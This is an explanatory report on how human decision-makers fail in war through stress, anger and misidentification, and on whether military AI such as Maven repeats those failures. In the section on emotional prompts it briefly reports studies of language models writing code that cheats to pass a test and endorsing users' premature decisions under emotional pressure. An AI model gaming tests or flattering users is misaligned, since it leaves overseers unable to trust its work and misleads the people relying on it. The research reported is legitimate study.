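# How human decision-makers fail in war, and whether AI repeats their failures

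## Who decides in war, and what AI now does

Soldiers, commanders and political leaders judge a situation and choose whether, where and how to use military force. They work with partial information, against an opponent who tries to deceive them, and often in a hurry. Their errors have killed civilians and friendly troops, wasted armies and brought states close to wars that neither side wanted.

Armed forces now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this AI is in decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend or rank options but formally leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, help staffs read intelligence and draft plans. Researchers have also tested them in the role of national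 leaders in simulated crises. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that militaries want decision support to process more information and to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it. Some advocates add that faster and broader analysis could spare civilians.

### Three levels of decision

The soldier or crew who fires makes the most immediate decision, judging whether the person, vehicle or aircraft in front of them is hostile and whether to shoot. They may have only seconds to decide and may be in danger themselves. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the weapon's operator normally holds the authority to engage the target in a planned attack once commanders have approved the mission.

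Staffs and commanders choose the targets. They work from imagery, intercepted signals, intelligence reports and databases, often far from the target itself. The US Air Force normally does its planned targeting 72 to 96 hours ahead, and attacks on certain sensitive targets may need approval from someone above the joint force commander.

Political leaders, with their senior advisers, decide whether to start a war, widen it or end it. Their main task is to judge an adversary's intentions, and they seldom face the same decision twice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) finds mistakes at every level of decision-making, from Napoleon's invasion of Russia and Churchill's Gallipoli campaign to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

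An error made at one level can show up at another. A pilot can hit the assigned coordinates exactly and still destroy the wrong building if the staff who supplied them misjudged what stood there. The failure is then the staff's, even though the pilot released the weapon.

A failure of judgment here means a decision that a competent person would not have made with the information they had or could have obtained before they had to act. Results are an unreliable guide to whether a decision was sound. A crew may check everything it can and still hit a family nobody could have detected, while a soldier who fires at an unidentified car may happen to hit enemy fighters. Deliberately attacking people known to be civilians is a crime rather than a misjudgment. Recklessness can be both, and observers may disagree about how to classify a single event. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*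 (2026) cites officials who blamed human error for the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran. A U.N. mission, however, saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### The kill chain, and where AI enters it

The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Its doctrine sets them out for dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that emerge outside the day's plan. These attacks may have to go through all six steps within minutes. Planned attacks involve the same work at a slower pace.

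In the find step, drones, satellites, radars or other sensors detect something that may be a target. Developers train image recognition models on large sets of images until they can pick out vehicles or people in new footage. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software, a potential target appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. Armed forces collect far more footage than they can watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 statement by the technology chief of the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

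Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are at least two years old. They also measure the software and the analysts separately. In service, analysts remain responsible for checking the software's labels, so the error rate that matters is that of the two working together.

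The fix step establishes what the object is and its exact location. US doctrine requires positive identification, for instance from the object's appearance, its electronic emissions or its reply to an identification signal. Crews and staffs must determine whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is and, where possible, what its operators intend to do. Misidentification, which means mistaking a civilian, an ally or a civilian object for a lawful enemy target, happens mainly at this step.

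At this step, AI is used for data fusion, in which software matches reports from many sensors and databases and shows them on one map. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes printouts. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The combined map can expose a contradiction between two sources, but it can also make an old database entry look like a live observation.

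During the track step, operators keep sensors on the target. If they lose it, they may have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. Image recognition can help them follow an object through video.

In the target step, staff choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. They also check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of places that forces may not strike, and obtain approval. This step can take longer than any other. Recommendation algorithms now use time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could carry out a strike. Language models search and summarise reports, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

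Software can also rank targets, and this affects which people and places an officer considers. Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets (NDTV, *War In The Time Of AI*).

In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack, and an operator carries it out. Decision-support systems formally stop before this step, while autonomous weapons can perform it themselves. Such weapons predate the present wave of AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that from the 1980s the American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched on that mode. The Ukrainian company Aero Center builds drones with automatic targeting, but its director, Ihor Matviyuk, told Military Times that an operator always commands the final strike. He said automatic targeting catches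 less than half of the targets because of camouflage.

The Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to a person, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

In the assess step, sensors record the damage and staff decide whether to strike again. Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to Klare, so the results of one round become the input of the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warns in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that several kinds of algorithm run in a chain, and the flaws of one feed into another. For example, if four stages were each right nine times in ten, independently of one another, and nobody corrected anything, all four would be right only about two times in three (0.9⁴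 ≈ 0.66). Human checks between the stages are meant to catch errors, but they work only if the checker looks at some independent evidence and not just the previous stage's output.

### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

Maven is the best-documented system of this kind in service and is the main example below. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it and built the present platform. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting.

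The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had over 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the following month (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Supporters often cite exercises in which about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison provides strong evidence about staffing and speed but little about accuracy under fire, since an exercise has no real civilians to misidentify.

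The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and by the White House's count American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the operation "leveraged" Maven for strike missions across the entire battle space, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A spokesperson said use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes). Terrill reports that defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

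Other claims rest on press accounts. Military Times reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, runs inside Maven, where it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. CSIS states as fact that Claude has powered Maven's language tools, but relies on news reports for its use in the war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also attributes Claude's role in targeting to reports. Defense One (2026) objects to accounts of a "Claude-based system" at Central Command, because Claude is one part of a larger platform. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use.

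Neither the confirmed facts nor the press accounts show how much the software decided. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from Iran. In a strike that "leveraged" Maven, an algorithm may have first proposed the target, or an officer may have picked the target and used the software to find an available aircraft. The published totals do not separate these cases or include the number of proposals that officers rejected.

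### How a human failure can carry over

A human failure carries over when it also appears in decisions that AI makes or shapes. This can happen by four routes, which are this report's own way of sorting the evidence and have not been established by experiment.

A model may have learned human errors from its training data. Image-recognition models learn from labels applied by people, and language models learn from human writing, including memoirs and strategy papers that contain their authors' misjudgments. If analysts habitually labelled a certain type of farm truck as a military vehicle, a model trained on those labels would tend to do the same.

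The people who use the software may still fail in the ways they would without it. They set the score above which it flags a target, read the result, and approve the strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, doubt early reports that Lavender left Israeli operators only seconds to decide on each strike. They interpret the system's use as reflecting the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. People may also show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

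The organisation may give an AI system the same records and pressures that it used to give its staff. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Pentagon investigators found outdated imagery among the causes of the Minab strike. An old image can mislead both an analyst with a paper map and an algorithm.

Finally, the error may come from the situation, whether a person or a machine decides. Fog, camouflage and deception remove information that both need. Maven's low score in bad weather therefore does not prove that the weakness is specific to machines. The Pentagon would have to publish the analysts' scores on the same images to show that.

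Failure can enter a single strike by several routes, and each calls for a different test. Researchers can look for a failure the model has learned by giving it a case with no person involved. They can look for a failure in the users by keeping the software's output the same and varying the users or their training. If the failure is organisational, correcting the database should reduce it for both people and machines. If every competent decision-maker still errs, the remedy has to change the situation by providing more time or better sensors, or by prohibiting firing.

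AI may also remove a human failure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that AI needs no sleep and does not succumb to human stress, although the officer who approves its output may. AI may also replace the old failure with a new one. A flawed model can misread the same kind of image in every headquarters that uses it, whereas a tired analyst misreads one image. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault produces the same mistake in many decisions. Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the conditions it meets in use, can make software fail on a scene that any recruit would read correctly.

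### Gaps in the historical record

Much of what historians know about human failure in war comes from inquiries into disasters, such as the downing of an airliner or the bombing of a hospital. Nobody writes a report on the thousands of vehicles that soldiers correctly let pass. Historians therefore rarely know the total number of decisions of a given kind, which they would need to calculate an error rate.

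The record on AI has the same gap. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. That counts against the claim of a proven benefit, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. More strikes, different targets or looser rules could also have caused it, and the number of strikes in which the military used the software is still secret.

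Single cases can be just as hard to interpret. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and, Shabibi writes, never released the results of a second review. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay in the software's detection, the commander's interpretation of it, or neither.

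Investigators also know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Soldiers said afterwards that prewar intelligence had placed the site on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. The warning looks decisive now. To judge the commanders who sent troops there fairly, investigators would also need to know how many other sites on the list Iran never hit.

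Armies also investigate themselves. The Army's report on Port Shuaiba concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent loss of life, but survivors told CBS News that nobody had fortified the buildings against drones. The report is nearly 400 pages, heavily redacted and unpublished. WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* reports that, according to an official, the inquiry looked for facts and circumstances, not wrongdoing, and recommended no discipline. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded by the drone, has asked for an outside investigation.

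Timing and staffing also affect what becomes public. Sources told The Straits Times that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the Minab report until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest. Military Times cites a Politico report that the Pentagon cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. A smaller team will probably confirm fewer errors, however many there are. Internal inquiries can still show how a failure can happen, because the military holds sensor recordings and message logs that no outsider can see, but they are weaker evidence of how often failures happen.

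Experiments can supply the missing denominators because every participant faces the same case and the researchers count right answers as well as wrong ones, but the participants are not under fire. For systems already in use, *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that units document AI flaws and user mistakes as the armed services already report mishaps. This would capture ordinary errors as well as fatal ones.

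## Fear, exhaustion and anger

An officer can have all the information needed for a sound decision and still decide badly because of fear or exhaustion. Danger, noise, heavy workload, time pressure and lost sleep cause combat stress, which mainly limits how much people can notice and remember. Anger also changes whom they are willing to hurt.

### How stress changes judgment

Stress reduces working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives an example from a warship's combat information centre, the room where officers follow radar contacts. An officer sees an aircraft at 10,000 feet. To know that it is diving, the officer has to remember that it was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and subtract. An officer who is following three or four other aircraft may forget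 the earlier number and so fail to notice the dive.

Stress also narrows attention, so people look at fewer cues and may fix on one task or one contact. This saves time if they have picked the right cue, but it is dangerous if they miss the one that would have shown an aircraft to be harmless.

People under stress also consider few alternatives, but stress is only partly to blame. Hutchins and colleagues report an analysis of 14 real incidents from Aegis warships, in which officers compared several courses of action in only 5 per cent of their choices. Experienced people usually recognise a type of situation and apply the usual response. This works well unless they misidentify the situation. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, a companion paper by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, reports that people then tend to form a few hypotheses from the earliest data and have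 trouble adding new ones, even when later data contradict them. Such early commitments are hardest to undo when there is no time to go back over the evidence.

Lost sleep slows reactions and causes brief lapses in which a person misses signals. People who have slept too little for several nights also tend to underrate how impaired they are, so a tired commander is a poor judge of when to hand over to someone else. Software needs no rest, but a tired officer can still miss its alerts during a lapse.

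### The US Navy's experiments

The Navy set up its research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after two opposite errors in the Persian Gulf. The captain of the USS Stark did not fire on an aircraft that then attacked his ship, and the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Merely making crews slower to fire would have prevented the second error but caused more errors like the first.

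In the programme's baseline experiment, Hutchins and colleagues tested six pairs of experienced naval officers in a mock-up of an Aegis combat information centre. In each pair, one officer played the commanding officer and the other played the tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the commanding officer's behalf. Other naval personnel played the supporting team. The pairs went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention and many more in the background. The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if it could have led to deaths or serious political embarrassment.

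There were 14 such errors on average, ranging from 9 to 22. The officers took only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to defend the ship once an approaching aircraft was close enough to release its weapon. Officers also reported approaching aircraft as turning away and forgot whether they had already warned an aircraft. On two occasions they engaged an aircraft without first completing the required steps.

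The study shows that trained officers make many mistakes in crowded and ambiguous situations. It had no calm condition for comparison, so it can't show how many of those mistakes came from stress and how many from the difficulty of the task.

A second experiment, reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), tested a remedy by giving eight expert teams a new display. The display plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so nobody had to remember the earlier numbers. It also showed which actions were due and listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat. Every team played two scenarios with the display and two without it, in varied order so that practice would not favour either condition.

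With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were obvious to everyone by then. Teams also took significantly more of the required defensive actions in time. They did not issue more warnings or point fire-control radar at more aircraft than they did without the display, so the gain did not come from greater aggression. Morrison and colleagues could not tell which part of the display produced the improvement.

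This is good evidence that software can reduce failures of memory and attention. The designers reduced these failures by showing officers the data and leaving the decision to them. A system that showed only its conclusion would also save effort, but officers would have less information to check it against.

A third experiment varied the stress itself. Teams of five fought low-stress and high-stress scenarios, received training, and then fought two more. They learned to offer information before anyone asked for it and to take over work from an overloaded colleague. Some teams also learned to have the tactical action officer summarise the situation at intervals. Green, who took part as a student at Monterey, concluded in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (1994) that the training worked, but found no conclusive effect of stress level on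 performance. In *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (1996), which reports on the experiment with sixty officers, Serfaty found that the training helped most under high stress.

The two findings are compatible. Only six teams took part at Monterey, two of them as an untrained control group, and an experiment that small can easily miss a real effect. "High stress" also meant a heavier workload in a laboratory, with no risk of death, so TADMUS is much better evidence about overload than about fear.

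### Forward panic

The sociologist Randall Collins argues in *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence* that no theory of individual motives will explain much of the violence that actually happens. He looks mainly at the situation rather than the character of the people in it. In his account, face-to-face confrontation makes most people tense and afraid, and this usually makes them incompetent at violence, so that they miss or hit the wrong person.

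"Forward panic" is Collins's name for one way the tension breaks. Two sides face each other and fear builds up. Then one side suddenly shows weakness by running, falling or giving up. The other side, driven by its pent-up tension, rushes forward and uses far more force than it needs. Collins told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that he chose the word "panic" because the emotional compulsion overwhelms higher brain function. The attackers behave much like a fleeing crowd, except that they run towards their victims. A French review of his book, *La violence, phénomène situationnel*, notes that he puts attacks on the weak in a separate category.

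The My Lai massacre is a hard test for the theory. On 16 March 1968 a US Army company entered a Vietnamese village where its officers had told it to expect an enemy battalion. Mines and booby traps had killed and maimed some of the company's men in the weeks before. The soldiers found old people, women and children, and met no resistance. They killed 347 people by the Army's count and 504 by the Vietnamese memorial's. Gray and Martin's *My Lai* treats the massacre and its aftermath as a struggle over outrage. The Army first reported a victory, and the public learned of the killings only in late 1969. The inquiries and trial that followed produced testimony detailed enough to make the case usable as a test.

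Collins's sequence fits the start of the My Lai massacre well, because the men were frightened and keyed up for a battle and then found themselves facing people who could not fight back. It doesn't fit the later killing, which went on for hours, with pauses. Soldiers gathered villagers into groups, led some of them to a ditch and shot them there on the orders of Lieutenant William Calley. A rush of released tension doesn't last a morning or involve guarding prisoners while waiting for instructions. Several soldiers also refused to take part, although they had faced the same situation. Forward panic may account for some of the first shots, but orders, hatred of the villagers and a wish to avenge dead comrades explain the rest better.

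The gap in the historical record matters here too. In almost every massacre by soldiers, the killers had been afraid and the victims were helpless, but few people recorded the patrols that felt the same fear, came upon people who were suddenly just as helpless, and did not kill anyone.

An autonomous weapon would not build up tension, so it could not panic in this way. But it could have carried out the killing at the ditch, which required only obedience to an order.

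### Revenge, and the 2006 survey in Iraq

Revenge can happen without a sudden victory. A soldier whose friend died on Monday may calmly and deliberately take it out on a driver at a checkpoint on Thursday. A pause to let the adrenaline subside might stop a panic, but it would do little to prevent revenge.

The best-known figures on anger and the treatment of civilians come from the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006), the fourth such team to study troops in Iraq and the first to ask about their conduct as well as their mental health. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines.

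| What troops reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property when it was not necessary | 10% of soldiers and Marines |
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% of soldiers, 38% of Marines |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | more than a third |
| Would report a team member for unethical behaviour | fewer than half |

The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports these results. About a third of the troops also said they had insulted civilians, according to the Sun Journal, and more than 60 per cent knew someone who had been seriously hurt or killed, or had seen a member of their team become a casualty.

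Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, according to Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general. She said the same of soldiers who had experienced heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health symptom.

The link is plausible, but the survey can't establish its direction because it measured anger and conduct at the same time. Losing friends may make a soldier angry and then violent, or serving in a violent district may produce both the anger and the opportunities for abuse. Some soldiers will also have concealed mistreatment. Ten per cent of all troops reported mistreating people, so even at double the rate, the share among the angriest was probably no higher than about 20 per cent. Anger is therefore a warning sign for commanders but a poor predictor of what one soldier will do.

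Exhaustion alone doesn't explain the answers. Army soldiers served tours about twice as long as Marines did and had lower morale and more mental health disorders, but Marines were less likely to say that civilians deserved respect. Differences in training, leadership or combat experience could explain this.

### Marshall's claim that most soldiers did not fire

Emotions may restrain soldiers as well as push them towards abuse. The most famous evidence for restraint is a claim by S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist and Army historian of the Second World War, in *Men Against Fire* (1947). According to American Heritage, he wrote that no more than a fifth of any American infantry unit in combat, and often only 15 per cent, had ever fired at an enemy. Many later writers took this to mean that ordinary people are deeply reluctant to kill.

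Marshall said he got the figure from group interviews with soldiers soon after they had fought. *S. L. A. Marshall's men against fire* (Chambers, 2003) describes these interviews as informal and open-ended. Such interviews can be a good way to reconstruct a battle, but they yield a percentage only if somebody asks each man whether he fired and writes down the answer. Witnesses have said that Marshall never collected such data systematically. The main critique is *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Spiller, 1988). Spiller told the History News Network that other historians had repeated the number for decades out of "intellectual sloth", because the ratio was an easy answer to a hard question.

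One of Marshall's defenders, a wartime colleague, wrote to American Heritage that the statistics were Marshall's own, but that he too believed many American soldiers were not aggressive. The letter is testimony from an experienced observer, and it supports Marshall's general impression but not his number. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Violence* calls the supposed human reluctance to kill a questionably documented assertion.

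Even an accurate count would have been hard to interpret. A rifleman may fail to fire because he pities the enemy, because he is too frightened to raise his head, or because he can't see anyone to shoot at. Only pity is a moral restraint that a machine would lack.

### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses the record of human misconduct in war to argue for autonomous weapons. He calls the present level of civilian casualties unacceptable and argues that robots could save civilian lives if they could obey the laws of war more reliably than human soldiers do, even if they were not perfect.

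Arkin's *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* gives several reasons to expect this. A robot has no right of self-defence, and a commander can sacrifice it, so it can hold fire until the target is certain. It will probably have better sensors than a human. Its designers can also leave out the emotions that cloud judgment or turn into anger and frustration.

The point about self-defence is the strongest, and simple arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose a shooter puts the probability that the figure ahead is an enemy at *p*, and gives weight *C* to killing a civilian and weight *E* to letting an enemy go. The expected loss is then (1 − *p*) × *C* from firing and *p* × *E* from holding fire, so firing looks better once *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *E*).

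If *C* is 9 and *E* is 1, the shooter fires only when more than 90 per cent sure. If the enemy may kill the shooter, *E* rises. At *E* = 9 the threshold falls to 50 per cent, although nobody has come to care less about civilians. A robot that doesn't count its own loss can keep the higher threshold. (The numbers are only illustrative, and they describe the pressure on a shooter. The law of war does not permit such a trade: in case of doubt, it presumes that a person is a civilian.)

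The weakness in this argument is that somebody has to choose *C* and *E* for the robot. If it guards a convoy, the enemy it spares may kill the soldiers behind it, and *E* goes up again. A commander who has just lost twenty men may lower the threshold out of fear or revenge, and the robot will apply that setting without emotion. If Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin are right that Israel's Lavender system reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted, it would be an example of this. The advantage Arkin describes is therefore real when a robot operates alone and its owners are willing to lose it, but it shrinks when the robot protects people or is too expensive to sacrifice.

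Arkin's design includes software meant to confine a robot to the laws of war and the rules of engagement, so in principle the robot could refuse an order that broke them. But it would refuse only in situations that its designers had foreseen and its sensors could recognise, and someone with access could switch the restriction off. Soldiers don't reliably refuse either, as the survey in Iraq suggests. But at My Lai some did, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and a group of villagers and got the villagers out, though no one had written him a rule for that situation. An army of identical machines would have no such dissenters unless its builders had designed some of them to dissent.

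Removing emotion also removes pity, which can lead a soldier to spare someone he could lawfully kill, such as a frightened boy with a rifle. Fear can also make leaders hesitate before a step they can't take back, and doubt and dread may have played some part when individual officers declined to act on nuclear alarms. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that AI advisers' lack of emotion, supposed to be one of their strengths, may be a weakness in a crisis.

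No one knows how much restraint an army would lose in this way, and we can't work it out from Marshall's figure or a few famous refusals.

In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reviews two rounds of this debate and argues that the objection to autonomous weapons doesn't rest only on error rates. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to support a ban. On that view, a ban could be justified even if robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Someone who cares only about how many civilians die will disagree, and better data won't resolve the disagreement.

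Some of the enthusiasm for Arkin's claims goes further than the claims themselves, which he limits to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. In his technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), he calls the work "very preliminary". The US Army funded the project, but Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the system. No published field trial compares such a robot with soldiers on the same mission, so his central claim remains a reasonable hypothesis.

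### Emotional prompts and language models

Arkin assumed that designers could leave emotion out. Large language models complicate this assumption because they learn from text that people wrote while frightened, angry or desperate. Researchers have begun to test whether emotional wording in a prompt, the text a user gives a model, changes the model's answer.

The result closest to command-post conditions comes from a study of everyday decisions. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions*, from August 2026, tested six commercial models with invented users who were overconfident and had weak evidence for their plans. In one scenario, a 29-year-old office worker with about 500 followers and a side income of about 75 dollars a month wants to quit and write full time. The facts of each scenario stayed the same while the user's expression of emotion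 varied. Five of the models endorsed the premature decision more often when the user was emotional, and the sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change. The study ruled out conversation length as the cause.

*Under Pressure* (2026) gave small language models a programming task with a constraint they could not honestly satisfy, then sent one of eight follow-up messages. The calm message asked for the most truthful answer. Another said the system was down and every minute was costing users. The models behaved differently depending on the wording, but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of emotion from the effect of instructions. The "pressure" message also said a narrow shortcut was acceptable, so a model that took it may just have been following instructions.

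*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that raising the emotional intensity of a prompt produced only modest additional change. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) examines whether a model holds anything like a lasting emotional state or merely repeats a label. Before a gambling task, models were asked to imagine a scene that would arouse anger or anxiety, and the prompt did not name the emotion.

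Researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as fear, anger and desperation, and that influence what the model writes. Their experiments suggest that strengthening the pattern for calm could make the model less likely to write code that cheats to pass a test. Changing a pattern directly gives stronger evidence of a cause than changing the prompt, since a prompt changes many things at once. InfoQ's *Anthropic Paper Examines Behavioral Impact of Emotion-Like Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) stresses that the finding does not imply that the model feels anything.

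None of this is fear as soldiers experience it. A soldier's fear comes from danger to his own body. It triggers a physical stress response, crowds out other thoughts and may last long after the shooting stops. A frightened message doesn't put the model in danger. It changes which words are likely to come next, and in human writing a distressed person often receives reassurance. These experiments don't show whether models have any feelings.

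An exhausted officer needs rest or a replacement, but staff using a language model can delete the emotional sentences from the prompt, ask again in a new session and compare the two answers. None of these experiments involved a decision to attack, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown. It could arise when an officer who has just lost soldiers describes the situation in angry or desperate terms, and the model agrees more readily that the strike should go ahead. The officer may then take advice shaped by their own emotion for an unemotional second opinion.

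## Mistaking civilians and allies for the enemy

Crews can misidentify a target even when their instruments are working. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks many aircraft at once by radar and combines the results on shared displays. It tracked the airliner accurately from take-off to impact, but the crew believed they were firing at a diving Iranian F-14 fighter.

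### What the Vincennes crew expected

In the week before the shootdown, Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, where military aircraft shared the runway with airliners. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. American ships had local orders to classify every aircraft coming out of Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". This background comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the record of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

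That morning the Vincennes had crossed into Iranian territorial waters while fighting Iranian gunboats. The fight brought the ship within a mile of the centre line of the airway between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, so an airliner on its normal route would fly almost straight at it. The captain, Will Rogers, later said that one reason he thought the aircraft was hostile was that it was heading towards the ship.

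### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

Fogarty's team reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes, its voice recordings and the crew's testimony. Times below are in Greenwich Mean Time and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet, leaving Bandar Abbas | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy"; the identification supervisor checks the airline timetable, but the flight is 27 minutes late |
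| 06:49 | About 4,000 feet at 40 miles | The ship broadcasts its first warning |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles | Reports of an F-14 spread; a gun jams, and the ship turns so hard that books and equipment fall off the desks |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells its superiors it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
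| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, then 12,000 feet at 14 miles | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending and speeding up, and decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet at impact | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05; the first missile leaves at 06:54:22 and hits at 06:54:43 |

The F-14 label probably came from a stray signal. A warship can query an aircraft by radio, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The Airbus replied only in Mode III, a format any aircraft may use. The crew associated the code 1100 in another format, Mode II, with Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor selected the Airbus on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment picked up replies from a fixed zone, which stayed over the airfield at Bandar Abbas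 because it did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and a military aircraft parked at the airfield may have replied. The supervisor saw "Mode II, 1100" and announced a possible F-14.

The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III response, but he still reported an F-14. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on one of the large screens. People looking at the screen couldn't tell from the label that the identification rested on one brief reading.

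The second error concerned altitude. In radio warnings, sailors gave the aircraft's height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, while others in the same room came to believe it was diving. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, some 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, the coordinator began to report that it was losing height. He feared that the officers had forgotten the aircraft while they fought the gunboats, so he broke in at every gap on the command circuit, and by the end he was shouting.

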